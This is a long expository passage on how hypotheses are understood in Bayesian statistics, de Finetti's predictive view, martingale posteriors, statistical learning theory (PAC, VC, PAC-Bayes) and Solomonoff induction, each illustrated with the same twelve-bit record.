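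A flat density gives each exact value of θ, including 1/2, a probability of 0. So someone who starts with one can never come to believe that the coin is exactly fair, though they can become nearly certain that θ is between 0.499 and 0.501. To allow for exact fairness, they have to give θ = 1/2 a positive prior probability.

Conditionalization also produces probabilities of 0 and 1. Once the twelve bits have been observed, the record has probability 1, and conditionalizing on it again changes nothing. This is a problem when someone thinks of a new hypothesis to explain old data. The model as a whole has probability 1 from the start, even if the statistician suspects that none of its hypotheses is true.

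If the only hypothesis in the model is "110 repeats forever", a 0 in the thirteenth place has probability 0, so Bayes' theorem requires dividing by zero and gives no posterior. The statistician then has to find a new model by some other means.

### A constant that nobody drew from a bag

The obvious objection is that no random process chose θ. The coin has the bias it was made with, so the pairs with the wrong θ could not have happened in the way that a different record could have.

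Bayesians reply that the prior describes how strongly somebody believes something before seeing the data, not a lottery. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use the example of an urn of white and black balls. The urn's composition is "given although unknown", even though the mathematics is the same as if somebody had chosen it at random before drawing the balls. The probabilities in the model concern how a person uses information.

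This seems to me a sufficient answer to the charge of confusion, but it has a cost.

Two people with the same data and different priors can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Fisher thought probabilities of this kind measured "merely psychological tendencies" and were useless for science.

Ignorance does not determine a prior either. Someone who knows nothing about θ might spread belief evenly over its values, so the probability that θ is below 1/2 is 1/2. Someone equally ignorant might instead spread belief evenly over the values of θ², the chance of two 1s in a row, and the probability that θ is below 1/2 is then 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic case of the same problem, Bertrand's paradox, in which three ways of being indifferent about where a needle lands give three different answers.

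The difficulty about betting also remains. If a degree of belief is what someone would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the belief is true, nobody could ever cash a ticket on "θ equals 2/3".

A person can also be unsure of something that is not an uncertain event in a model of this kind. The thousandth decimal of π is the same digit in every outcome, so the probability that it is a 7, say, is either 0 or 1, even for someone who hasn't worked it out.

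### De Finetti's stricter view

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the theory of probability as degree of belief, took the problem of the uncashable ticket seriously. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he held that only events people can verify have probabilities, a part of his view that most interpreters overlook. On this view, "the thirteenth bit is 0" can have a probability, but "θ equals 2/3" cannot if θ is supposed to be a hidden physical chance, which de Finetti denied existed.

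He still had to explain why statisticians get good results by talking about θ. His explanation starts from a judgement about observable things. A person regards a sequence of bits as exchangeable if they consider all rearrangements of a record of any length equally probable, as with 110, 101 and 011.

The representation theorem, which Fong, Holmes and Walker trace to de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, concerns an endless exchangeable sequence. For bits it has two parts:

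1. With probability 1, the proportion of 1s settles down to some limit as the sequence goes on. Call this limit θ.
2. The probability of any particular record with n ones among t bits is the average of θ^n × (1 − θ)^(t − n), weighted by the person's probabilities for the limit.

The average in part 2 is what a Bayesian calculates with a prior over coins of unknown bias. Someone who has judged only that order doesn't matter therefore behaves as if there were a coin with a fixed bias θ and they had a prior over θ. There is a one-to-one correspondence between priors and exchangeable ways of predicting bits.

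For example, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and his followers studied a rule that, after n ones in t bits, sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to (n + 1)/(t + 2). The rule doesn't use θ. It gives 110 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and 011 a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Averaging θ² × (1 − θ) under a flat prior also gives 1/12, because the flat prior is the one that matches this rule. Under the rule, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 9/14 after the twelve-bit record and 9/15 after the unexpected 0.

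The sequence has to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. If we draw both balls from a bag that holds one marked 0 and one marked 1, the orders 01 and 10 are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but 00 and 11 are impossible. No mixture of coins does this, because any coin can land the same way twice.

Under the theorem, "θ equals 2/3" is the set of endless records in which the proportion of 1s tends to 2/3. This set is an event in the space of data alone, so the pairs are no longer needed. It still cannot be verified, because no finite record fixes a limit. Fortini and Petrone therefore describe parameters, in de Finetti's scheme, as an intermediate step between past observations and predictions. De Finetti concluded that statistical hypotheses were dispensable.

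Other Bayesians keep hypotheses because it is often easier to think of a mechanism that might have produced the data, and to judge how plausible it is, than to write down a complete rule for prediction.

Exchangeability is also a stronger commitment than it may seem. A person who gives "110 repeats for ever" a prior of 0.01, as in the table, considers 110110110110 about 29 times as probable as its reordering 111111110000, so the order matters to them and the theorem doesn't apply. Mathematicians have since proved similar theorems for weaker judgements. For example, someone might treat the bits at every third position as interchangeable with one another, and the remaining bits as interchangeable among themselves, which leads to two limiting frequencies instead of one.

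*De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) cites the view that de Finetti's 1937 paper was the first major event in the rebirth of Bayesian statistics. It also cites the complaint that few English-speaking mathematicians had really tried to interpret what he wrote.

### Parameters as functions of missing data

Statisticians have recently turned the predictive view into a method of calculation. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) starts from the idea that people are uncertain about a parameter θ only because they haven't seen all the data. Anyone who had the complete, infinite dataset could compute θ from it.

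They rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949, which implies that two ways of drawing a value of θ at random from a Bayesian posterior give the same distribution. One is to draw it directly. The other is to simulate the next observation from the current prediction, update the prediction as if the simulated observation were real, repeat this indefinitely, and then compute θ from the real and simulated data together.

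Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a bell curve, for which the posterior mean of the centre was 1.84. They simulated a thousand further observations many times. In each run the estimate settled on a different value, and the distribution of these values was very close to the exact posterior.

If the simulation needs only a rule for predicting the next observation, the rule doesn't have to come from a prior. For the twelve-bit record, one can start with an urn holding eight balls marked 1 and four marked 0. One then repeatedly draws a ball, records its mark, and puts it back with another ball of the same mark. After thousands of draws, the proportion of 1s hardly moves. Repeating this from the original twelve balls gives a different proportion, and the distribution of these final proportions is the posterior for θ. Under this posterior, the probability that θ is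 above 1/2 is 0.887.

The remaining 0.113 is the urn's probability that θ is at most 1/2. It equals the p-value against a fair coin for an experimenter who planned to stop at the fourth 0, but the p-value is a probability of data, calculated on the assumption that the coin is fair.

This procedure is the Bayesian bootstrap. The better-known bootstrap of the statistician Bradley Efron uses the same urn but draws only twelve balls and never adds any. Each set of twelve draws gives a new estimate of θ, and the spread of these estimates shows how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. The Bayesian version keeps the twelve observed bits fixed and simulates different future bits.

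Fong and colleagues allow only prediction rules under which simulated data do not, on average, raise or lower the prediction. The urn meets this condition. The probability of a 1 is now 8/12, and after the next draw it will be 9/13 with probability 8/12 or 8/13 with probability 4/12, which averages 8/12. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the resulting distribution of θ is a martingale posterior. The condition is weaker than exchangeability, but it still excludes the rule of the person who expects 110 to repeat, because that person gives a 1 a probability of 0.986 in thirteenth place and 0.021 in fifteenth.

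Later work has loosened the condition further. *TabMGP* (2025) calls "martingale posterior" something of a misnomer, since any prediction rule that settles to a limit yields a posterior. *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) allows the average prediction to drift at each step if the drifts shrink fast enough to have a finite total.

Battaglia and colleagues use this freedom to improve on a common approximation. Exact posteriors for models with many parameters can take very long to compute, so statisticians often approximate them by treating the parameters as independent. This tends to understate the uncertainty, but the resulting predictions are often good. Battaglia and colleagues simulate future data from those predictions and recover the parameters from the completed data. In a bell-curve model with several related parameters, they prove that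 their method's error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, while the usual approximation's error does not.

Choosing a prediction rule requires judgement, just as choosing a prior does. Fong and colleagues concede this, but consider it no more subjective than choosing a likelihood. If the rule is exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that it corresponds to a prior, even if nobody specified one. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states this as an equivalence between coherent exchangeable prediction and Bayesian updating on an unknown law. In regression, where the aim is to predict one quantity from others, the statistician must also decide how to simulate those other quantities. *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* (2026) examines how that choice affects the posterior.

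A poor rule for simulating data gives a poor posterior, because the simulated data add no information to what the rule already contained. For the lady who identified five cups of tea out of five, the urn contains five balls marked "right" and none marked "wrong". Every simulated future is therefore a string of successes, and the posterior assigns probability 1 to her never erring. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) therefore distinguishes the rule that generates the simulated data from the process that generated the real data, and proposes a correction intended to make the stated uncertainty more reliable.

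The predictive view works best when the complete data are finite. Suppose the coin will be tossed only twenty times, and let θ be the proportion of 1s in those tosses. After the first twelve tosses, the urn gives a probability of 0.945 that more than half of the twenty will be 1s. Even de Finetti could accept a bet on that, because the remaining eight tosses would settle it.

The predictive approach works less well for hypotheses about causes. If two mechanisms would always produce the same data, no function of the data can distinguish them, so the approach has no event for the difference between them. In a joint space, the mechanisms can be separate events with separate priors, but their likelihoods are always equal, so no amount of data will change the ratio of their probabilities.

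## A labelling function, in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a hypothesis is a function that assigns a label to each input. A spam filter, for example, takes any email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A computer produces this function from emails that somebody has already sorted, and the aim is to sort future emails correctly. Machine learning often does not assign probabilities to hypotheses.

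In the twelve-bit record, the objects are positions and the labels are bits. For simplicity, suppose a function may use only a bit's place in a repeating cycle of three. Positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 count as input 1, positions 2, 5, 8 and 11 as input 2, and the rest as input 3. The record 110110110110 then gives twelve examples, four for each input. Inputs 1 and 2 always have the label 1, and input 3 always has the label 0.

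### Functions, classes and errors

A hypothesis is a function h that gives a label h(x) to every possible input x. With three inputs and two labels, 0 and 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. Each can be written as three digits, from 000 to 111, which are the labels for inputs 1, 2 and 3. The hypothesis class H is the set of functions from which a learning method may choose. Here it contains all eight.

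A loss function assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The training error of h is its average loss on the examples, so on the record the training error is 0 for 110 and 4/12 for 111.

Users care more about new examples. Learning theorists assume that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from some probability distribution D over input-label pairs. The true risk of h is the probability that h mislabels a pair drawn from D. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, stress that the theory makes no further assumption about D, whereas classical statisticians usually start from a family of distributions. Because D is unknown, nobody can calculate the true risk, and the training error has to stand in for it. Empirical risk minimization means picking a function in H with the lowest training error.

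The true labelling, which learning theorists call the concept, is distinct from the hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote the computer scientist David Wolpert's remark that a truth and a guess "are different objects". The concept may lie outside H, or there may not be one. If a coin with a θ of 2/3 produced every bit, the same input would sometimes have the label 1 and sometimes 0. The best function would then be 111, with a risk of 1/3. The risk of 110 would be 4/9 if the three inputs were equally common. Even so, it would be odd to call 111 true, since a third of the labels would be 0s.

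The function 110 doesn't determine how often input 3 turns up. It also doesn't give the probability that the actual bit there will be 0, because it outputs only a label. Bayes' theorem needs the probability of the data given the hypothesis, which a labelling function alone doesn't provide. The distribution D gives the data a probability, but D isn't the hypothesis.

### A bound for a function with no errors

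A learning method can use evidence to select a labelling function, and evidence can also support a probable upper bound on that function's true risk. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) set out the best-known framework for such bounds, usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Valiant also required that a computer find the function in a reasonable time, but the statistical part of the theory does not depend on this requirement.

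Suppose the class is finite and the function makes no training errors. Let m be the number of examples, and call a function bad if its true risk is above a limit ε.

1. A bad function labels one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε. It labels m independent examples correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad functions, where |H| is the size of the class, so the chance that any of them gets through without an error is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
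3. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all the examples has a true risk of at most ε. Here |H| = 8 and m = 12, so with δ = 0.05, ε is ln(160)/12, or 0.423. (Using (1 − ε)^m instead of the looser exponential bound lowers this to 0.345.) The bound applies to 110, the only function that fits all twelve examples.

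Part of the 0.423 comes from having searched the class. If someone had chosen 110 before looking at the data, the class would have had one member and the bound would have been 0.250. With a class of 4,096 functions, the bound would be 0.943, which is too high to be useful.

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent draws, but these are not. The inputs came in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and each bit may have depended on the one before it. The first step of the proof multiplies probabilities, which is valid only for independent examples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that the standard theory does not account for the order of the examples or for a distribution that changes over time, so it doesn't cover time series. The figure of 0.423 would be valid if someone had picked twelve positions at random from a very long record and found these labels.

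Even then, the 95% would describe the procedure, as with Neyman's confidence intervals, and not the chance that 110 has a risk of at most 0.423. If the coin with a θ of 2/3 had produced the labels, the risk of 110 would be 4/9, or about 0.444, which is above the bound. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns that people easily misread such guarantees. A conclusion about the selected function requires another step, such as Fisher's argument that either the function is accurate or something improbable has happened.

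Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, ranks this kind of guarantee against others. The best guarantee is that a method eventually reaches exactly the true answer, the next best is that it has a high chance of reaching it exactly, and the weakest is that it has a high chance of getting close. Lin advises seeking the highest standard that the problem allows, and argues that this one principle justifies the separate standards used in testing, estimation and supervised learning. He adds a loss function to every problem and treats truth as a loss of zero, which makes the different kinds of hypothesis easier to compare, though a hypothesis is still an answer such as "fair" in one problem and a number in another.

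### When no function fits

The thirteenth position is the first place in a new cycle, so its input is 1. Input 1 now has the label 1 in four examples and the label 0 in one. A function must give each input one label, so none of the eight functions fits the record any more.

Every function now has at least one error, so the bound for a function with no errors no longer applies. Empirical risk minimization still works and selects 110 again, because 110 has one error in thirteen, while 010 has four and the others have five or more. A Bayesian whose only hypothesis was "110 repeats for ever" could not have updated on this data, because Bayes' rule would have required dividing by zero.

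A guarantee for this situation can't assume that H contains a perfect function, and learning theorists call it agnostic. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, by which the training error of one fixed function differs from its true risk by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²). Adding up over the class as before gives

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

For eight functions, thirteen examples and a δ of 0.05, the bound is 0.471. With probability at least 95%, all eight functions have training errors within 0.471 of their true risks. Sterkenburg calls this a "what you see is what you get" guarantee.

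It also justifies selecting the function with the lowest training error. That function's true risk is at most ε above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the best function in the class. The best function's training error is at most ε above its own true risk. The selected function's true risk is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best function.

With thirteen examples, these guarantees are nearly useless. The true risk of 110 could be as high as 0.077 + 0.471 = 0.548, which is worse than the 0.5 risk of choosing each label by tossing a fair coin. The limit of 2ε is 0.942. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a smaller bound on the average over all samples, √(ln |H| / (2m)), which is 0.283 here. More data would help, but slowly, since a hundred times as many examples would reduce ε only to a tenth of its value, or 0.047.

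The loss of certainty at the thirteenth bit doesn't change the choice of function, but it raises the bound on the function's risk from 0.423 to 0.548, mostly because the argument that applies to a function with errors is weaker.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting the functions in a class doesn't work when the class is infinite. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of how flexibly a class can fit data. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, it contains a function that gives those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

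The eight functions on the cycle shatter all three inputs, so their VC dimension is 3. The functions that label every position 0 up to some point and 1 from there on have a VC dimension of only 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. They can give any single position either label, but none of them gives an earlier position a 1 and a later one a 0, so they shatter no pair.

The central theorem of the field is that a class has the guarantees of the last section, whatever D is, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Up to a constant factor, the possible gap between training error and true risk is then

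√( (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

A class can look simple and still have an infinite VC dimension. The functions that label x by the sign of sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which any labelling can be fitted by choosing α.

A class must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the worked example breaks this rule because its cycle of three was chosen to match the record. A class that follows the rule might contain the repeating patterns of every length. Its VC dimension is infinite, since a long enough pattern can produce any labels on any finite set of positions. After the thirteenth bit, the pattern that repeats all thirteen bits has no errors, and empirical risk minimization would select it over 110.

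Vapnik and Chervonenkis's answer was structural risk minimization, which divides a large class into simpler subclasses and adds a penalty to the training error. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a sequel to the 2023 paper, explains how the penalty works. Each subclass gets a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weight sets the subclass's share of the permitted failure probability δ, so a lower weight means a larger penalty.

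Suppose that patterns of length k get a total weight of 2^(−k), divided equally among the 2^k patterns of that length. Each pattern then has a weight of 4^(−k), and its score is

training error + √( (ln(1/weight) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With thirteen examples and a δ of 0.05, "always 1" scores 0.385 + 0.411 = 0.795, and the thirteen-bit pattern scores 0 + 0.899. The pattern 110 has the lowest score, 0.077 + 0.525 = 0.602, despite its one exception, because a pattern that avoids the exception would add more to the second term than it removes from the first. As guarantees, these scores are no better than guessing, and they again assume independent examples, but the ranking agrees with what most people would conclude.

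### No free lunch

All these guarantees only compare the selected function with the others in the class H. It is probably not much worse than the best function in H, but that one may itself be terrible. Results that Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s seem to make this limitation far more serious.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the results with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2^8 = 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not tasty. If someone has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the remaining two are still possible. Whatever a learning method predicts for those two, it is right about both kinds in one of the four cases, about only one kind in two cases, and about neither kind in one case. Its error on the untasted kinds, averaged over the four cases, is therefore exactly 1/2, even if it always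 predicts against the evidence.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the result to two scientists who choose differently from the same set of algorithms, and concludes that nobody has an a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject this reading of it. The average treats all 256 labellings as equally probable, which assumes that an independent toss of a fair coin decides the label of each untasted bowl. Someone who held the corresponding prior about the twelve-bit record would give the next bit a probability of 1/2 after any run of bits, however regular. In such a world there is nothing to learn, so all methods fail equally. Wolpert asked his critics to justify a different distribution. Sterkenburg and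 Grünwald reply that he needs to justify the uniform one, and that it isn't clear what a probability of a whole learning situation would mean.

They keep a weaker result that does not depend on an average. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone performs badly in some situation where another rule performs well.

But empirical risk minimization isn't a rule of this kind, because it takes two inputs, the data and a class. Given the class, we can compare it with the opposite method, which selects the function with the most training errors. On the twelve-bit record, the opposite method picks 001, which is wrong every time. With enough independent examples, empirical risk minimization approaches the best function in the class and the opposite method approaches the worst, whatever D is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that the two are equally justified.

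This answers Wolpert on the choice of method but leaves open the choice of class. It doesn't explain why we should expect a cycle of three, or any repeating pattern, to predict the bits. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that any explanation would rely on earlier inferences, which have their own assumptions, and that this regress ends in the old problem of induction. They argue that the theorems add nothing to that problem. A Bayesian faces the same difficulty in choosing a prior.

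### Attaching belief to a function

The most direct way to decide how strongly to believe in 110 is to turn the function into a hypothesis that gives the labels a probability. Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, rewrites a function f as a conditional distribution that gives the label f(x) a probability of 1 and every other label a probability of 0. The resulting likelihood is too strict for the record, because all eight functions have a likelihood of 0 after the thirteenth bit.

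A noise model allows for exceptions, as the cautious version of "110 repeats for ever" did. If each label differs from h(x) with probability η, independently of the others, a function with k errors in m examples has the likelihood

η^k × (1 − η)^(m − k).

h still assigns no probability to the inputs, but it doesn't need to if their distribution is the same for every h, because that distribution cancels in Bayes' theorem. With η = 0.1 and equal priors for the eight functions, the posterior probability of 110 falls from 0.9995 after twelve bits to 0.998 after the thirteenth.

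Adding a noise rate to the function turns the hypothesis into a family of probability distributions over labels, one for each input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe Bayesian machine learning in these terms. It uses a prior over conditional distributions, whereas empirical risk minimization uses a set of functions. The high posterior depends on the assumption that one of the eight functions, with a noise rate of 0.1, produced the labels.

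#### Gibbs posteriors

Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed a way to update beliefs without a noise model in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (2016). They use the loss directly. The new weight of a function is

prior(h) × e^(−w × total loss of h),

divided by the sum of these quantities over the class. The result is a Gibbs posterior, and w is its learning rate, which sets how much each error counts. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued for the exponential form on grounds of coherence: updating on two batches of data in turn should give the same result as updating on both at once.

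The learning rate makes a great difference to the posterior of 110, again with equal priors:

| Learning rate w | After twelve bits | After the thirteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.919 |
| 2.197 | 0.9995 | 0.998 |

The last row repeats the result of the noise model, because a noise rate of η is equivalent to w = ln((1 − η)/η), which is ln 9 ≈ 2.197 when η is 0.1. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood and w is 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem.

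The belief is also about something different. A Gibbs posterior of 0.919 for 110 is a degree of belief that 110 has the lowest true risk in the class, which can be true even if no function produced the labels. That is an advantage when every hypothesis is false. The drawback is that the learning rate w has to be chosen separately. A likelihood fixes how much one error should count, but a loss doesn't, since a mistake could as well be scored 10 as 1. Statisticians have suggested several ways to set w, and if someone picks it for convenience, the posterior's confidence depends partly on that arbitrary choice.

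#### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, combine weights on functions with a guarantee of the PAC kind. Let π be a prior over the class, chosen before the data, and let ρ be any other distribution over the class, which may depend on the data. The distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) × ln(ρ(h)/π(h)).

It is 0 if ρ equals π, and ln 8 if π is spread evenly over eight functions and ρ puts all its weight on one. In a common version of the bound, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

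average true risk ≤ average training error + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ),

where both averages use the weights in ρ. They describe someone who draws a function at random from ρ for each new prediction.

After thirteen bits, the Gibbs posterior with w = 1 has an average training error of 0.099 and a divergence from the even prior of 1.71. The bound is therefore 0.61, which is again worse than guessing. With 1,300 independent examples, the same average error and the same weights, the bound would be about 0.16.

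The prior in this bound doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. A bad prior makes the bound loose, because a ρ that fits the data will then be far from π, but it can't make the bound false. In a Bayesian calculation, by contrast, only someone who accepts the prior has reason to believe the posterior. Both approaches use the formula for the Gibbs posterior, the distribution that minimizes w times the average number of errors plus KL(ρ‖π). The learning rate therefore sets how much fitting the data counts relative to staying near the prior.

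### Short descriptions and Occam's razor

If ρ has to put all its weight on a single function, the score used above for repeating patterns is a bound with the same structure, and its penalty depends on ln(1/weight). Even in an enormous class, a function has a good bound if it fits well and somebody gave it a high weight in advance.

Andrew Gordon Wilson relies on this in *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025) to argue that no new theory is needed to explain the accuracy of large neural networks on new data. Many researchers had concluded otherwise because these networks can fit even random labels, which makes bounds based on the VC dimension useless for them. If the weight of a function halves with every extra bit of its shortest description, the penalty depends on the length of that description and not on the number of parameters. For example, if 100,000 bits are enough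 to describe a trained network, and it learned from a million independent examples, the penalty is about 0.19 whether it has a million parameters or a billion.

Sterkenburg thinks that learning theory supports a narrower principle than Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer simple hypotheses. Guarantees are stronger for simpler classes, so anyone who wants guarantees has a reason to keep the class simple, or to use a method that chooses a more complex function only if it fits the data sufficiently better. This means-to-ends argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Knowledge of the subject is a reason to choose a richer class, because a very simple class may contain no good function, and the simplest class has only one member, which leaves nothing to learn.

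The argument doesn't favour simple individual functions. The bound of 0.423 depended only on the class having eight members, so any other eight functions would have given the same figure, however long their descriptions. Judea Pearl, who connected simplicity and credibility in 1978, conceded that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". The length of a description also depends on the language. In a language with a single symbol for the thirteen-bit pattern, that pattern would have a shorter description than 110.

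This objection doesn't invalidate Wilson's bounds, because they hold for any language fixed beforehand. But the bounds don't explain why descriptions in the usual languages are short for networks trained on real data. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) looked for part of the explanation in the networks. They repeatedly set a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which function from strings of bits to single bits it computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method, came up far more often than others, so the networks are biased towards such functions before any training.

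Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) treats this result as interesting but only a starting point. Any method of prediction favours functions that are short in some language, so finding that a method is biased towards one kind of simplicity doesn't explain why it succeeds. An explanation also has to identify the data for which that bias is appropriate.

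## A program, in Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that takes every possible program as a hypothesis and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Leonid Levin made the proposal mathematically precise a few years later. Nobody has to choose a hypothesis class to suit the problem, because the programs cover everything a computer could print. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the theory arguably solves the problem of formalizing the best possible inductive inference. But Sterkenburg concludes in *Solomonoff Induction* that there can be no universal method of prediction.

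### Random programs on a toy machine

The programs run on a monotone machine, which *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines as a computer with three tapes. The machine does its calculations on a work tape, where it can move in both directions. It reads its program from an input tape and writes to an output tape, one bit at a time, and it can't move backwards on either. Reading more of the program can therefore lengthen the output but can't change what the machine has already written. The machine never has to stop, so a short program can produce an endless sequence.

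Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose each bit on the input tape. A particular program of length ℓ then turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the probability that the output begins with a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p for x. A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x, perhaps followed by more bits, and would no longer do so without its last bit. Counting only minimal programs avoids counting the same tosses twice.

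A toy machine makes the sum easy to work out by hand. It counts the 1s at the start of its input until it reaches a 0. If there are k of them, it reads the next k bits and prints that block for ever. The program 1110110, for example, starts with three 1s and a 0, so its block is 110 and it prints 110110110... A program with a k-bit block is 2k + 1 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−(2k+1)), which is 1/128 for 1110110.

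Rathmanner and Hutter derive such weights from a principle of indifference. If all 1,048,576 strings of twenty bits are equally probable programs, the 8,192 that begin with 1110110 make up 1/128 of the total. The toy machine ignores whatever follows those seven bits, so all 8,192 strings have the same output. Shorter programs get more weight because more of the twenty-bit strings begin with them.

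After the record 110110110110, only the following programs are left:

| Block | Length of program | Weight | Share of what is left | Thirteenth bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 7 | 2^(−7) | 0.984 | 1 |
| 110110 | 13 | 2^(−13) | 0.015 | 1 |
| 110110110 | 19 | 2^(−19) | 0.0002 | 1 |
| The whole record | 25 | 2^(−25) | 0.000004 | 1 |
| All longer blocks that begin with the record | 27 or more | 2^(−25) in total | 0.000004 | 0 for half the weight |

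The probability of a 0 in thirteenth place is half the share in the last row, or about 1.9 in a million.

The 0 eliminates every program shorter than 27 bits. Half of the remaining weight belongs to the program that repeats all thirteen bits, which prints a 1 next. The other half belongs to blocks of fourteen bits or more, and is split evenly between 0 and 1 as the next bit. The probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

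Each program of this kind gives the record a likelihood of either 1 or 0, so evidence can eliminate some of these programs but cannot change the relative weights of the rest.

### The pattern with one exception

Most people would probably describe the thirteen bits as the pattern 110 with one exception. The toy machine has no short program for this, because it can only repeat a block from the beginning. A universal machine has one, because it can simulate every other monotone machine. Each of its programs is a code word for some machine followed by a program for that machine. No code word is the beginning of another, so the universal machine can detect where the code word ends.

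A small extension of the toy machine shows the difference. The extended machine first reads one extra bit. If that bit is 0, it runs the rest as a toy program. If the bit is 1, it reads a number n, then a toy program, and flips the nth bit of that program's output. The number is written in binary after a run of 0s, one fewer than its binary digits, so that the machine can detect where the number ends. Since 13 is 1101 in binary, its code is 0001101. The program for "110 for ever, except at position 13" therefore has 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 bits, while the program for the unbroken pattern has 1 + 7 = 8.

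On the extended machine, the probability of a 0 in thirteenth place is about 0.007, nearly 4,000 times as high as on the original toy machine. After that 0, programs for the pattern with this exception have almost all the weight. The probability of a 0 in fifteenth place, where the pattern has a 0, is then about 0.9986, compared with 1/8 on the original machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the general result that, for a very simple sequence, the probability of an exception at step n is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Here K(n), the Kolmogorov complexity of n, is the length of the shortest program that prints n and then stops. It is low for round numbers, so an exception is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. They admit that this may seem absurd, but point out that both probabilities are tiny and that simple numbers do matter more often in nature. Also, people who have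 lost count of the ravens they have seen would have to average over the possible counts, which would smooth out the peaks in probability at simple numbers.

### Programs that assign probabilities

A program that prints fixed bits can't represent a biased coin, but a universal machine can use the rest of its random input as coin tosses. To print a 1 with probability 2/3, it reads input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 until it can tell whether the number is below 2/3, and prints a 1 if it is. This procedure can give exactly 2/3 because it has no fixed number of tosses, though it needs only two on average. The Machine Learning Subwiki raises the doubt that coin tosses can only approximate a probability such as 1/3, and that is true of any fixed number of tosses.

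Every monotone machine T turns random input into random output in this way. Let λ_T(x) be the probability that T's output begins with x. λ_T may not be a probability measure, because the output can end. On the original toy machine, for example, an input that begins with 0 has an empty block and prints nothing. Half of all random inputs begin with 0, so the output is empty with probability 1/2, starts with 0 with probability 1/4, and starts with 1 with probability 1/4.

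A semimeasure is a function ν that allows for such losses. It gives each finite string a number that is not negative, and it satisfies

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

A probability measure satisfies both with an equals sign.

The semimeasures that come from monotone machines are also semicomputable, which means that a computer can produce better and better approximations to ν(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds the weight of each one that prints x. It can't determine how close an approximation is, because a program that hasn't printed x yet may still print it later.

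The probabilistic version of Solomonoff induction uses semicomputable semimeasures as its hypotheses. Its predictor is the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where the list contains all semicomputable semimeasures and the weights are positive and add up to at most 1. Rathmanner and Hutter set the weight of each ν to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A 0 in thirteenth place only multiplies the weight of "each bit is 1 with probability 2/3" by 1/3 before the weights are rescaled.

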